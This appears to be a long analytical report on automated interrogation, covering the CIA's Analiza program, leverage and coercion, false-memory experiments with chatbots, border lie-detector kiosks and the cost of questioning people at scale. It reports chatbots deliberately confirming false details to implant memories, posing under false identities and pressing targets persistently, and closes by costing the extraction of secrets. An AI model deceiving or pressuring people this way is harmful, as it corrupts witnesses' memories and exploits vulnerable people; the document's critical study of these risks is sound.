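The CIA tried automating an interrogation in the early 1980s. "Interrogation of an Alleged CIA Agent", a 1983 paper in the agency's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, describes sessions between a man with the pseudonym Joe Hardesty and a microcomputer program called Analiza. The program played an interrogator working for a foreign power. The agency released the paper in 2014.

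Analiza searched Hardesty's answers for keywords and phrases, as ELIZA had done. According to the passages quoted in Reason's *Revealed*, it also had a bank of questions for starting new topics, and it stored his answers for use in later sessions. Two sets of measurements guided its questions. "Focus variables" recorded the subjects he tended to concentrate on, and "profile variables" tracked his hostility, inquisitiveness, talkativeness and understandability. The program could respond defensively when it detected hostility.

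ClearanceJobs (2014), a trade publication for people with security clearances, reports that the program also returned to subjects Hardesty seemed to avoid. Avoidance is harder to detect than concentration on a subject, because a keyword program cannot easily tell an evasive answer from one it has failed to understand.

Some of Analiza's replies were prewritten threats. Vice's *The CIA Used Artificial Intelligence to Interrogate Its Own Agents* reproduces an exchange in which the program warned Hardesty that with his attitude he would not leave the country for a long time. When he asked what it meant, Analiza told him that he knew, and it answered his next question with another question. When he denied working for the CIA, it accused him of lying.

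The program was probably evasive because it could not explain its own threat. Playing an interrogator made this limitation look deliberate, as playing a therapist had done for ELIZA, so the exchange reads like a tense interrogation.

Published accounts differ on what Analiza was for. Szoldra, in *6 Of The Most Fascinating Stories From The CIA's Huge Archive*, writes that the agency was using it to help officers withstand interrogation. Vice describes training only as a possible use, with recruits practising on the program before facing a human interrogator. Vice's account fits better with the paper's description of the program as "primitive" and "crude". Neither account reports that Analiza obtained a secret or made anyone confess.

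A modern chatbot would not need a keyword list or a bank of prepared threats. An operator could use a few sentences in a system prompt to instruct it to keep track of what a person dwells on, and it could explain a threat if asked. It would still have no more power than Analiza to stop someone from leaving the country.

### What a chatbot can do, and what it needs help with

A chatbot can accuse someone and repeat a question on its own. Its operator can also instruct it to presume guilt. In a 2003 experiment described by Kassin and colleagues, questioners who expected a suspect to be guilty asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder. This made suspects sound defensive, and people who later heard the recordings judged even innocent ones guilty. A system prompt that calls Dana the leaker might affect a chatbot's questions in a similar way, since the model generates them from what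 the prompt says about her.

Minimisation also needs only language. People in the transcript experiments inferred leniency from reading alone, so the effect does not depend on a detective's voice or expression. But they were not suspects, and Dana might take an excuse from a chatbot less seriously than one from someone with the power to be lenient.

A chatbot can invent evidence in a single sentence, unless the model refuses. GPT-4o invented evidence when it persuaded people of conspiracy theories. Fake images can add to the effect. In a 2009 experiment, researchers edited video to make it look as if participants had taken money they hadn't taken during a gambling game, and every participant confessed. Making such a video takes other software, which need not be part of the chatbot.

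Reading a person's reactions usually takes more than text. A chatbot can analyse someone's words, and its software can record how long they take to reply, but observing a face or voice requires a camera or microphone. Thomasen's *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire!* divides an interrogator's work into persuading a suspect to provide information and judging whether it is true. Sensors are meant to help with the second task, though that does not mean they can reveal lies. Thomasen also cites research suggesting that artificial characters may build rapport easily because they seem less threatening, partly because they are like characters in a game, but a detainee who knows who owns the machine is unlikely to experience it that way.

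A chatbot mostly cannot isolate someone. It can discourage them from calling a friend, but it cannot take away their phone. An app can try to tire someone out by sending messages all night, but a person at home can mute it. Keeping someone awake against their will requires control of the room, as does withholding food or medical care. Violence would require a person or a robot. *Stranger Than Science Fiction* (McAllister, 2017) discusses robots in relation to the torture convention.

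A detention centre might let the chatbot that questions detainees also control the lights, approve phone calls or schedule hearings. The chatbot could then reward answers and punish silence without a guard in the room. This power would come from the centre's authority over the detainee rather than from more sophisticated language.

### Why leverage makes words coercive

Leverage is the power to harm someone or withhold something they need. If an unknown chatbot accuses Dana of theft, the accusation is unpleasant, but she can close the window. Her employer's chatbot can accuse her in the same words with her job at stake. At a border, the accusation could stop her from entering the country, and in custody, it could affect when she is released. A lender's chatbot has leverage if it can call in a debt she cannot pay, and a blackmailer's chatbot has leverage if it can expose her.

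How menacing a chatbot sounds is therefore a misleading measure of its coercive power. The manipulative farewells taken from companion apps kept new users only briefly, and those users could leave whenever they liked. The rewards that lead suspects to confess falsely, such as sleep or a phone call, work because someone else is withholding them.

A good objection to putting so much weight on leverage is that an authority, a confident lie or a series of small demands can evidently overcome people who are technically free to leave. The students who signed false confessions to crashing a computer were not in custody. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, which Kassin and colleagues compare to an interrogation, 65 per cent of participants obeyed orders to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, though nothing physically stopped them from leaving.

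People can also keep talking because they are innocent. In a mock crime experiment, 81 per cent of innocent participants gave up their right to silence, compared with 36 per cent of guilty ones. Many of the innocent participants said they did so because they had nothing to hide. An employee who knows she leaked nothing may likewise answer a chatbot's questions for an hour without seeing how a harmless remark about a colleague could be used.

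These cases show that a chatbot could obtain a damaging or false admission without coercion. Lying to someone who is free to leave is manipulation, not coercion, though it may do as much harm as a threat. Leverage adds a penalty for leaving, which still works after the person has seen through the lie.

People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot can find it hard to leave even though they can close the window. The threat of losing the chatbot gives its operator some leverage over them without confining them or binding them by contract. This leverage depends on their attachment, whereas a jailer can hold someone who feels nothing for the questioner.

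Blackmail is a more serious exception. Suppose Dana confides in a chatbot about an affair, then closes the app and deletes it. The operator still has the log and can threaten to send it to her husband. She started the conversation freely and could end it at any point, but it gave the operator leverage over her. Her freedom to leave therefore depends on what the operator can still do to her afterwards.

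### The same ten questions in three places

A hypothetical chatbot works through a fixed list of ten questions, keeping a kind tone throughout. It asks how the person slept, whether they have eaten, what medicines they take and whether they have used alcohol or drugs this month. It then asks whether anyone has hurt them, what they are afraid of, whom they trust and whom they have spoken to this week. Finally, it asks whether anything is on their conscience and whether they want to add something.

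| | Voluntary health app | Employer's compulsory chatbot | Detention-centre terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the answers | The user and a nurse | A manager | Officials deciding on release |
| What silence costs | Some health advice | A disciplinary warning | A phone call and an earlier hearing |
| What an answer about drugs may lead to | Treatment | Dismissal | Longer detention |
| What the names of trusted people are used for | Suggesting someone to call | Identifying possible leakers | Finding associates to question |

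The health app asks questions to support its users. They can skip the one about drugs and still get help with sleep. If the company secretly sold their answers to an insurer, the app would be deceptive, but users could still leave without a penalty. If the company threatened to publish their answers, it would be blackmailing them.

The employer's version is harder to judge. A warning might be unbearable to someone whose visa depends on the job. For that person, the questions about drugs and trusted friends are coercive even though the chatbot makes no threats, because the threat comes from the company's policy. Letting staff skip questions would help only if managers couldn't see who had skipped them.

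The detention-centre terminal puts the most pressure on people because they cannot go elsewhere to eat, sleep or call a relative. Calling the questions voluntary means little if refusing to answer delays a hearing. Even in custody, the same ten questions could be ordinary medical care if the answers went only to an independent doctor and detainees faced no penalty for silence. Detainees would also need good reason to believe this, because someone who wrongly expects to be punished for silence feels the same pressure.

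A developer who tested only the chatbot's messages would find the three versions equally harmless. The operator of the detention-centre terminal would not need to ask the model for a threat, so training it to refuse to write threats would make no difference.

### AI in official questioning so far

The closest real system to an automated official interrogator is a border kiosk. In the early 2010s, researchers mainly at the University of Arizona, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, built prototypes with an animated character on a screen. As Thomasen describes it, the character would ask travellers questions and might show them pictures of contraband, while cameras, a microphone and other sensors recorded their reactions. The system would then decide whether to send them for further screening. Preliminary studies found that the character's facial expressions helped people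 speak more fluently.

The kiosk was meant for screening, not for extracting confessions. But a traveller who walked away from a working version would probably not get across the border, so even polite questions would put considerable pressure on them to answer. The prototypes do not show how people would respond if the system accused them or kept them for hours.

*Psychologically based Virtual-Suspect for Interrogative Interview Training* (2016) describes a program that plays the suspect for police trainees. Each of the trainee's statements changes the virtual suspect's psychological state and may send the interrogation in a different direction. In Analiza's proposed use in training, the machine was the interrogator instead. Both could be valuable because a trainee can practise without frightening a real suspect, but neither shows how well a machine would question one.

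Police have adopted AI for many other tasks. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) reports that departments in New Jersey use it to look for clues in an old missing-child case, track people and vehicles through cameras, and draft incident reports. The undercover personas that Massive Blue sells to police talk to suspects, but the suspects can stop replying and don't know they are being questioned.

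Intelligence officers may also use AI to prepare for conversations they conduct themselves. In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), former case officer Thomas Mulligan urges the agency to consider how AI could help officers persuade agents and potential recruits. He makes few claims about what officers already do.

None of this work reports a trial of a conversational AI interviewing real suspects, witnesses or asylum seekers, and none documents a government using one for coercive questioning. That is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because police and intelligence agencies often keep such projects secret. Without such trials, claims about how well a machine would interrogate a prisoner rest on experiments with volunteers and on what human interrogators have done. Researchers could not ethically imprison people and wear them down to test those claims, but they could test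 an AI in voluntary, information-gathering interviews with real witnesses.

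## How far answers given to an automated questioner can be trusted

Even a willing witness can give false answers. The wording of a question can change what the witness remembers, so an automated interviewer may create errors as well as record them. Developers have also tried to make automated interviewers that judge whether people are lying, mostly for use at borders.

### How a question changes a memory

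People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, using what they saw, what they expected and what they have heard since. A leading question can add details to the memory. If an interviewer asks what colour the robbers' car was, a witness who saw no car may picture one to answer. Later, the witness may remember the picture and forget that it came from the question. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

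In a classic experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. Their estimates differed markedly depending on whether the question said the cars had "hit", "bumped" or "contacted" each other. A speed estimate is partly a guess, though, so the verb may have changed people's guesses more than their memories.

The evidence that suggestion can create a memory is stronger. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which 25 per cent of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall. A larger replication found 35 per cent. They also cite an analysis of eight similar studies, which found that about 30 per cent of people formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46 per cent when the suggestion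 included details about the person and an exercise in imagining the event, without a photograph. A chatbot that stores what people confide, as Dana's does, already has such personal details.

### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Chan, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, then randomly assigned 50 to each of four conditions. The control group went straight to a memory test. A second group first filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot.

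The other two groups answered the same questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. One version followed a fixed script and did not comment on the answers. The other used GPT-4 and was instructed to confirm the false details. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot said the answer was correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. That participant later reported having seen it.

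| Condition | False details accepted in the first test | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people, so people in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.8 details on average. Their number of false memories barely changed in a week, while the control group's nearly doubled. The memory test may have caused that increase, because its questions mentioned things like the tattoo to people who had never heard of them.

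On a scale from 0 to 3, the GPT-4 group's average confidence in false details was 1.02, compared with 0.48 in the control group. A week later the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. These averages partly reflect how many people had false memories, because people scored 0 for a false detail they didn't accept and at least 1 for one they did. Confidence in true details was about the same in every group.

GPT-4's comments seem to have contributed more to false memories than the chat format did, since the scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more of them than the form. But the experiment had no human interviewer, so it cannot show whether a police officer making the same comments would have produced fewer. Some participants may also have deferred to the "police" without forming a false memory.

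An operator could cause similar errors by accident. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a chatbot might praise a witness's mistaken answer without being instructed to.

### False details slipped into a conversation

A follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), tested 180 people on an article they had read. The articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Some participants then read a summary by GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, while a control group did neither. The summaries and conversations were either honest or mixed a few false points with true ones.

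People who talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

The misleading chatbot also lowered people's confidence in what they correctly remembered, which the police chatbot had not done. A person who has begun to doubt accurate memories may be easier to talk into a false account. But the participants had no personal stake in the articles, and the researchers tested them immediately, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would remember their own actions months later.

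Images may have a similar effect. The MIT Media Lab describes another experiment in which people saw photographs and then AI-generated videos based on altered versions of them. These people had about twice as many false memories as people who saw the unaltered photographs again.

Nobody appears to have repeated the chatbot experiments with newer models. The results might vary considerably by model, as they did when researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories.

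### The Arizona border kiosk

Lie detectors are meant to catch deliberate deception, so even a perfect one would accept an answer that a witness gave from a false memory. The border kiosk built at the University of Arizona is one of the few automated interviewers that researchers have tested on real travellers.

The kiosk is called AVATAR, short for Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessment in Real-Time. While its on-screen character asks questions, sensors record the traveller's eyes, posture and voice. Software flags unusual responses for a human officer. It compares each response with the same person's others, so general nervousness should not count against anyone. One of its developers said in Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station* that the kiosk was not designed to indicate that someone was lying. But its name suggests that it was, and an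 officer who sees an answer marked in red might well take it as a sign of lying.

In a 2010 test in Warsaw, half of a group of European border guards packed mock bombs in suitcases and tried to get past the kiosk. It caught all of them, along with some guards who had no bomb, a developer told Security Today (2011). This result means little without the number of false alarms, because a machine that flagged everyone would also catch every bomber. The developer also said the system had been about 89 per cent accurate in the laboratory, compared with 54 per cent for people.

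The best-documented field trials took place in Nogales, on Arizona's border with Mexico, in 2011 and 2012. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes 258 interviews with people applying for faster border crossings. The applicants had already passed background checks. The AVATAR kiosk analysed only their voices and played no part in the decisions on their applications.

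The software flagged 34 per cent of answers as suspicious in the first trial and 39 per cent in the second, or about five answers per applicant. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21. Flags were about equally common for American and Mexican citizens, which is reassuring about bias by citizenship, but the researchers did not test whether any of the flags were right.

The kiosk also misrecorded some answers. It recognised only three words, "yes", "no" and "repeat", and observers in the first trial saw many cases in which it recorded a yes as a no or the reverse. Background noise sometimes registered as an answer. One woman realised she should have answered differently but could not go back. Such errors could matter a great deal when the kiosk asks whether someone has ever used illegal drugs.

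University of Arizona researchers later worked with Frontex, the EU's border agency, to test the kiosk on passengers at Bucharest airport (University of Arizona, 2013), and Canada's border agency tried it in 2016. By then the team claimed a success rate of 60 to 75 per cent, according to Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*.

### The EU's iBorderCtrl project

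The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ended in August 2019. At home, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard while software analysed their faces through a webcam. At the border, a human guard would see a score for how truthful they had seemed.

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, tested the lie detector on 32 people. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered truthfully. The other 17 had a false identity and carried a forbidden item in their luggage, such as soap powder that stood for drugs. The software split the videos into one-second clips and measured 38 features in each, including eye and face movements. It then learned which combinations of features were associated with lying.

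To test the software on strangers, the researchers nine times trained it on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one liar and one truth-teller. On average, it was right 74 per cent of the time about liars and 76 per cent about truth-tellers, but its accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. When the training data included other moments from the interviews of the people being tested, accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, probably because the software had learned to recognise those people's habits.

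*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), an independent critique, argues that the sample was too small to support even the lower figures. The researchers had more than 86,000 pieces of video, but pieces from one person resemble each other, so the software was effectively learning from about 30 examples. The liars were also playing a role, and a volunteer hiding soap powder may not behave like a smuggler or a frightened refugee.

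A journalist from The Intercept tried the lie detector at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but it judged four of her answers false (*We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*, 2019). A Hungarian officer told her that the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw her results only after requesting them under European privacy law.

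The project did not produce an error rate, and one traveller's experience cannot establish one. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's official summary, describes extensive pilot tests in three countries but gives no accuracy figures. In *Parliamentary question* (2020), Commissioner Johansson replied that the trials had involved only project staff, which is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's report. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who sued for the project's documents, writes in *iBorderCtrl* that the Commission admitted the project had never evaluated how often the system was wrong. In 2021 and 2023, EU courts let the authorities withhold details of the technology as commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot measure the error rate themselves.

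No lie detectors were in use at EU borders in 2024, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), but research has continued. Bonini (2026), in *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*, reports a complaint in the European Parliament about a Dutch tool that looks for signs such as blinking, leaning and laughter. The Commission answered that funding research did not imply using the results.

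### What behaviour reveals about lying

No known facial expression or gesture reliably accompanies lying. *The politics of deceptive borders* cites reviews which found that judgements based on non-verbal behaviour are close to chance in accuracy. One explanation is that honest people also work hard to appear honest when a lot depends on it. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation who has helped British police with interviewing, told The Intercept that iBorderCtrl was "not credible" for this reason.

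The developers of iBorderCtrl accept that no single sign reveals a lie, but argue that software can find combinations of small signs that people miss. Such combinations might exist, and some newer results are better than chance. In *Deception Detection Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025), software that analysed the faces and voices of both people in a conversation reached 71 per cent accuracy.

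Words may be a better guide to deception than facial expressions. Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues found in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* that software identified true and false accounts with up to 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for lay judges and 59 per cent for experts. But they used only 62 transcripts, and the software may have learned the peculiarities of that small collection, so it needs testing on different people telling different lies. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) argues that AI is no better at spotting liars than people are.

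### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a lie detector flags 80 per cent of liars and clears 80 per cent of truthful people, which would make it more accurate than iBorderCtrl was with strangers. It screens 10,000 travellers, of whom 100 (1 per cent) are lying.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truthful | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

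The machine flags 2,060 people, of whom only 80 are lying, so the chance that a flagged traveller is lying is 80 ÷ 2,060, or about 3.9 per cent. An accuracy of 80 per cent means that the machine flags 80 per cent of liars, not that 80 per cent of the people it flags are lying. Honest travellers outnumber liars by 99 to 1, so a 20 per cent error rate among them produces 1,980 false alarms.

The share of a lie detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people who lie. *The politics of deceptive borders* uses iBorderCtrl's own accuracy figures and assumes that 5 per cent of travellers lie. Under 14 per cent of flags would then be correct. About a quarter of travellers would have to lie for half of the flags to be correct. If only 1 per cent lie, a detector that catches 80 per cent of liars would have to clear more than 99 per cent of honest travellers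 for half of its flags to be correct.

The kiosk's developers knew about this problem. Slides from the National Center for Border Security and Immigration (2009), the Arizona group behind AVATAR, warn that people's accuracy at detecting lies is "deeply affected by base rates".

The flags in the example could still be useful. Officers who questioned only the flagged travellers would find 80 of the 100 liars while talking to about a fifth of the crowd. That may be reasonable if a false alarm means only two minutes of polite questions for an honest person, but only if officers treat a flag as a reason to ask one more question and not as evidence of guilt. It also requires an accuracy that neither border system has demonstrated in the field.

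The numbers are worse when an organisation is looking for one person. If Dana's employer used the same detector on 200 staff to find a single leaker, it would flag about 40 innocent people and have a one-in-five chance of missing the leaker.

### When the machine acts on its own verdict

O'Shea and colleagues planned for iBorderCtrl's animated guard to change its attitude from one question to the next, depending on how deceptive the last answer had seemed. Their experiment used a still picture of the guard and did not test this feature. If the feature were used, the guard would treat a person differently even when a truthful answer was wrongly judged deceptive.

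If the guard in the example became sterner with everyone it flagged, it would put pressure on about 25 honest people for every liar. Some would become tense or explain themselves at length. If the software associated those reactions with lying, it would rate these people's next answers as more deceptive, and the guard would become sterner still. Asking the same person again would not correct the error, because whatever made an honest traveller look deceptive the first time would probably do so again.

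Pressure can also make innocent people confess, as it does in police interrogations. If only one in twenty of the 1,980 honest travellers admitted something false, there would be 99 false admissions, more than the number of true ones even if all 80 flagged liars confessed. Unless someone checked the admissions against other evidence, the operator would count all 179 as successes and conclude that the lie detector worked well.

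A generative chatbot could make this worse by telling people that its records contradict them, as the police chatbot did with the tattoo. Some wrongly flagged people might then come to believe the accusation. An operator can avoid much of this by keeping the lie detector's scores away from the software that chooses the questions.

### Whether a machine could ask fewer leading questions

Human interviewers also lead witnesses, and without a script that anyone can inspect. In Nogales, where the kiosk asked fixed questions, observers noted that officers "often told the applicants how to respond". A well-designed automated interviewer could ask every witness the same neutral questions and record its own exact words. Experts could check the questions beforehand, and a defence lawyer could do so afterwards.

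The false-memory experiments offer some indirect support for trusting answers given to an automated questioner, since chatting with a machine does not seem to distort memory much if the machine says nothing false. The scripted chatbot did no significant harm beyond that of the misleading questions, which could have been removed. In the follow-up, people who discussed the article with an honest chatbot recalled fewer false points than those who talked to the misleading one.

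Fixed questions have drawbacks too. The kiosk asked applicants whether they had ever used another name, which confused people who had changed theirs when they married. A Mexican applicant had to ask whether the United States counted as a foreign country. The kiosk could not clear up such misunderstandings quickly, as a human officer could. A chatbot built on a language model could explain its questions, but the same freedom would let it suggest an answer or praise a wrong one.

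One precaution is to keep the details of the case out of the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot that has never received a report of a tattoo is unlikely to suggest one. The chatbot could ask the witness to describe everything they saw, follow up only on what the witness has mentioned, and never say whether an answer was right. This resembles the information-gathering interviews that police in England and Wales adopted.

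None of these experiments compared chatbots with trained officers, so it is unknown whether a chatbot would do this better. Researchers could test this fairly by showing people a filmed crime, assigning them to a chatbot or a trained interviewer, and counting the true and false details in their accounts. Until then, an automated interviewer is easiest to justify for taking a first account from a willing witness, with a full recording and a person available to correct mistakes.

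## How an always-available automated questioner differs from a human one

The best comparisons between automated and human questioners come from hiring, market research and debt collection, where companies already use both. Job applicants and borrowers are not prisoners, but borrowers who have fallen behind on payments have good reason to avoid a debt collector's questions.

Luxton's list of advantages for health care, drawn largely from his 2014 paper, includes availability, low cost, tirelessness and an adjustable manner. Recall, consistency and the ability to make contact first are further advantages. All of them can also help an operator put pressure on someone.

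| Feature | Use in care | Use for pressure | Evidence that machines differ from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Help at three in the morning | Questions when the target is tired | Good for availability, none for its effect under pressure |
| No fatigue or boredom | Patience with a slow recovery | Asking long after a person would stop | Good, from debt collection |
| Many conversations at once | No waiting list | Trying everyone | Follows from how software works |
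| Low cost | Care where clinicians are scarce | Pursuing people who aren't worth a professional's time | Strong against professionals, weak against cheap labour |
| Recall | No need to repeat a medical history | Checking tonight's answer against every earlier one | Shown for storage, not for catching lies |
| Consistency | The same standard for every patient | A harsh policy without exceptions | Good, from job interviews |
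| Adjustable identity and manner | A familiar dialect | A false friend or official | Good for passing as human, thin for tailoring |
| Making contact first | Checking on someone at risk | Pursuing someone who has gone quiet | Common in practice, but it can backfire |

### Availability and persistence

A chatbot can reply at any hour, and people seem to value this. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) compared an AI voice interviewer with human recruiters. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants given the choice picked the AI, perhaps for convenience. Technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI's interviews, so even an automated interviewer is not always available.

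Availability is also of little use if people don't turn up. Aka and Palikot (2025) report in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* that 75 per cent of applicants whom a recruitment platform invited to an AI interview did not complete it.

A chatbot's constant availability is more dangerous to someone who cannot avoid it. Lack of sleep makes people more suggestible, and an operator could have the chatbot ask questions at two in the morning without paying anyone to stay up. The experiments on chatbots did not vary the time of day, so we can only guess how much questioning at night would add to the risk.

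Debt collection provides the best evidence on persistence. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days. The researchers compared debts just below this threshold with debts just above it. The AI kept calling each borrower who still owed money almost twice a day for a year, while the human callers' rate dropped below that.

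The human callers' pay depended partly on what they collected, so they may have stopped because a small old debt wasn't worth their time, rather than because they were tired or bored. The result for the borrower is the same either way, because a human questioner, unlike the software, eventually has something better to do.

Persistence didn't make the AI more effective, however. After about a month it had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers, and after a year it was still about 5 points behind. In a separate randomised experiment with larger debts, the AI called for the first few days and people then took over. The human callers soon made up most of the shortfall, but the remaining 0.8 points barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

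Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay in the first call they answered when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites related experiments by Alain Cohn and colleagues, in which people cheated significantly more when dealing with a machine than with a person. People can find it easier to confide in a machine because no one is judging them, and this apparently also makes it easier to lie to one.

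The lender's AI was primitive by current standards. It sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories, answered from scripts and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. A recent language model raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, so AI's disadvantage in debt collection may have shrunk or disappeared. But the charity result may not carry over to debt collection, because agreeing to a small donation is more pleasant than paying a late debt.

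### Recall and consistency

A human interviewer relies on memory and notes, whereas software can include every earlier conversation in the model's input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists models that accept a million tokens at once at the ordinary rate. Tokens are pieces of text, and a million of them amount to about 750,000 English words. If Dana and her employer's wellbeing chatbot exchanged 2,700 words a night for three months, their whole history would fill about a third of that space.

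A model can have room for the text and still miss the one remark that matters. Recall of earlier sessions does seem to keep people talking. Over five days, a chatbot with summaries of those sessions drew out more personal experiences than one without them. Recall is less clearly useful for catching liars, because honest people describe the same event differently from one month to the next, and a questioner that compares everything will find many contradictions that are not lies.

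The strongest evidence on consistency comes from the hiring trial, in which Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters', though they still adapted to each person. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive a job offer. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the AI disclosed what it was at the start. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* counts over 70,000 applicants, including those who could choose their interviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that went directly to either the AI or a human interviewer.

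Smaller studies suggest that an automated interviewer collects more material in the same time. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned students to a text interview about asking for help with their studies, conducted by either a trained person or a small language model, and analysed 41 interviews. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65 per cent more text from students, although both kinds of interview took about the same time. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable one.

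*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with professional interviewers in interviews with homeowners about windows and doors. The AI matched the professionals in depth and covered more themes, but people sounded more positive and energetic with a human interviewer. Only 24 people had a human interviewer, and the researchers recruited them separately, so the comparison is rough.

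An automated questioner's consistency benefits whoever writes its instructions. Human interrogators have their own habits and scruples, so they apply a harsh policy unevenly, whereas a harsh instruction in a system prompt applies to everyone the system questions. An operator could also try one approach on half of the targets and another on the rest, then keep whichever got more answers. Such a test is much harder to run with human staff who improvise.

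Mistakes spread in the same way. On the first day of Guven and colleagues' study, the AI repeated questions and in one interview produced long irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the system. Staff at a detention centre might not notice such faults, or might treat a prisoner's confused replies as evasion.

### A false identity and the first message

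A chatbot can also disguise itself more easily because it can adjust its manner. Undercover officers adopt false identities too, but each can maintain only a few, and a middle-aged man cannot easily sound like a teenage girl. A chatbot can pose as a nurse to one person and a fellow protester to another within the same minute.

An AI questioner's most valuable disguise may be passing as human. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers. When the AI disclosed at the start that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80 per cent. There is much less evidence that tailoring its manner to each person increases pressure. In the largest persuasion experiments, personalisation added less than half a point to the effect on political opinions.

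Contacting someone first can be an act of care, and Luxton recommends that health services have a person ready to contact users who appear to be in danger. But an operator can also use first contact to pursue someone who has stopped replying. The Chinese lender used several phone numbers so that borrowers could not easily block it. Its system also dialled automatically for human callers, so a machine can start the contact even when no AI takes part in the conversation. With conversational AI, the system can also talk to everyone who answers.

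### One interviewer against 10,000 conversations

A worked example shows how much scale matters. Suppose an operator wants to find people who will reveal a damaging secret, and doesn't mind who they are. The operator could hire a professional interviewer, who charges about $300 an hour according to Deng and colleagues, or $150 for a half-hour conversation. At ten conversations a day, 10,000 conversations would take the interviewer 1,000 working days, or about four years, and cost $1.5 million.

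The other option is a text chatbot. Suppose the system prompt is 750 words long and each conversation has 30 exchanges, in each of which the target writes 30 words and the chatbot replies with 60. The model rereads the system prompt and the dialogue so far before each reply, so over the conversation it processes about 83,400 tokens of input (30,000 for the system prompt and 53,400 for the dialogue) and writes 2,400.

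In early autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. At those prices, the conversation would cost about one cent. It would cost about 38 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, since Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A model that reasons before replying would cost more, and discounts for rereading the same text would lower the cost.

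The 10,000 conversations would take half an hour if they all ran at once. A new customer probably couldn't do this because providers limit how fast customers can send requests, but spreading the conversations over 24 hours would require running only about 208 at a time.

The next table assumes that the human is ten times as good as the chatbot at obtaining the secret. It also assumes that nobody leaves a conversation with the human, while three-quarters of people abandon the chatbot, as the job applicants did.

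| One day's work | Human interviewer | Chatbot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations offered | 10 | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Conversations completed | 10 | 2,500 | Assumption for the human, drop-out rate from Aka and Palikot for the chatbot |
| Success rate | 10% | 1% | Assumption |
| Secrets obtained | 1 | 25 | Calculation |
| Cost | $1,500 | $95 (Luna) to $3,816 (Opus 5.5) | Published prices, charging for all 10,000 conversations in full |
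| Cost per secret | $1,500 | About $4 to $153 | Calculation |

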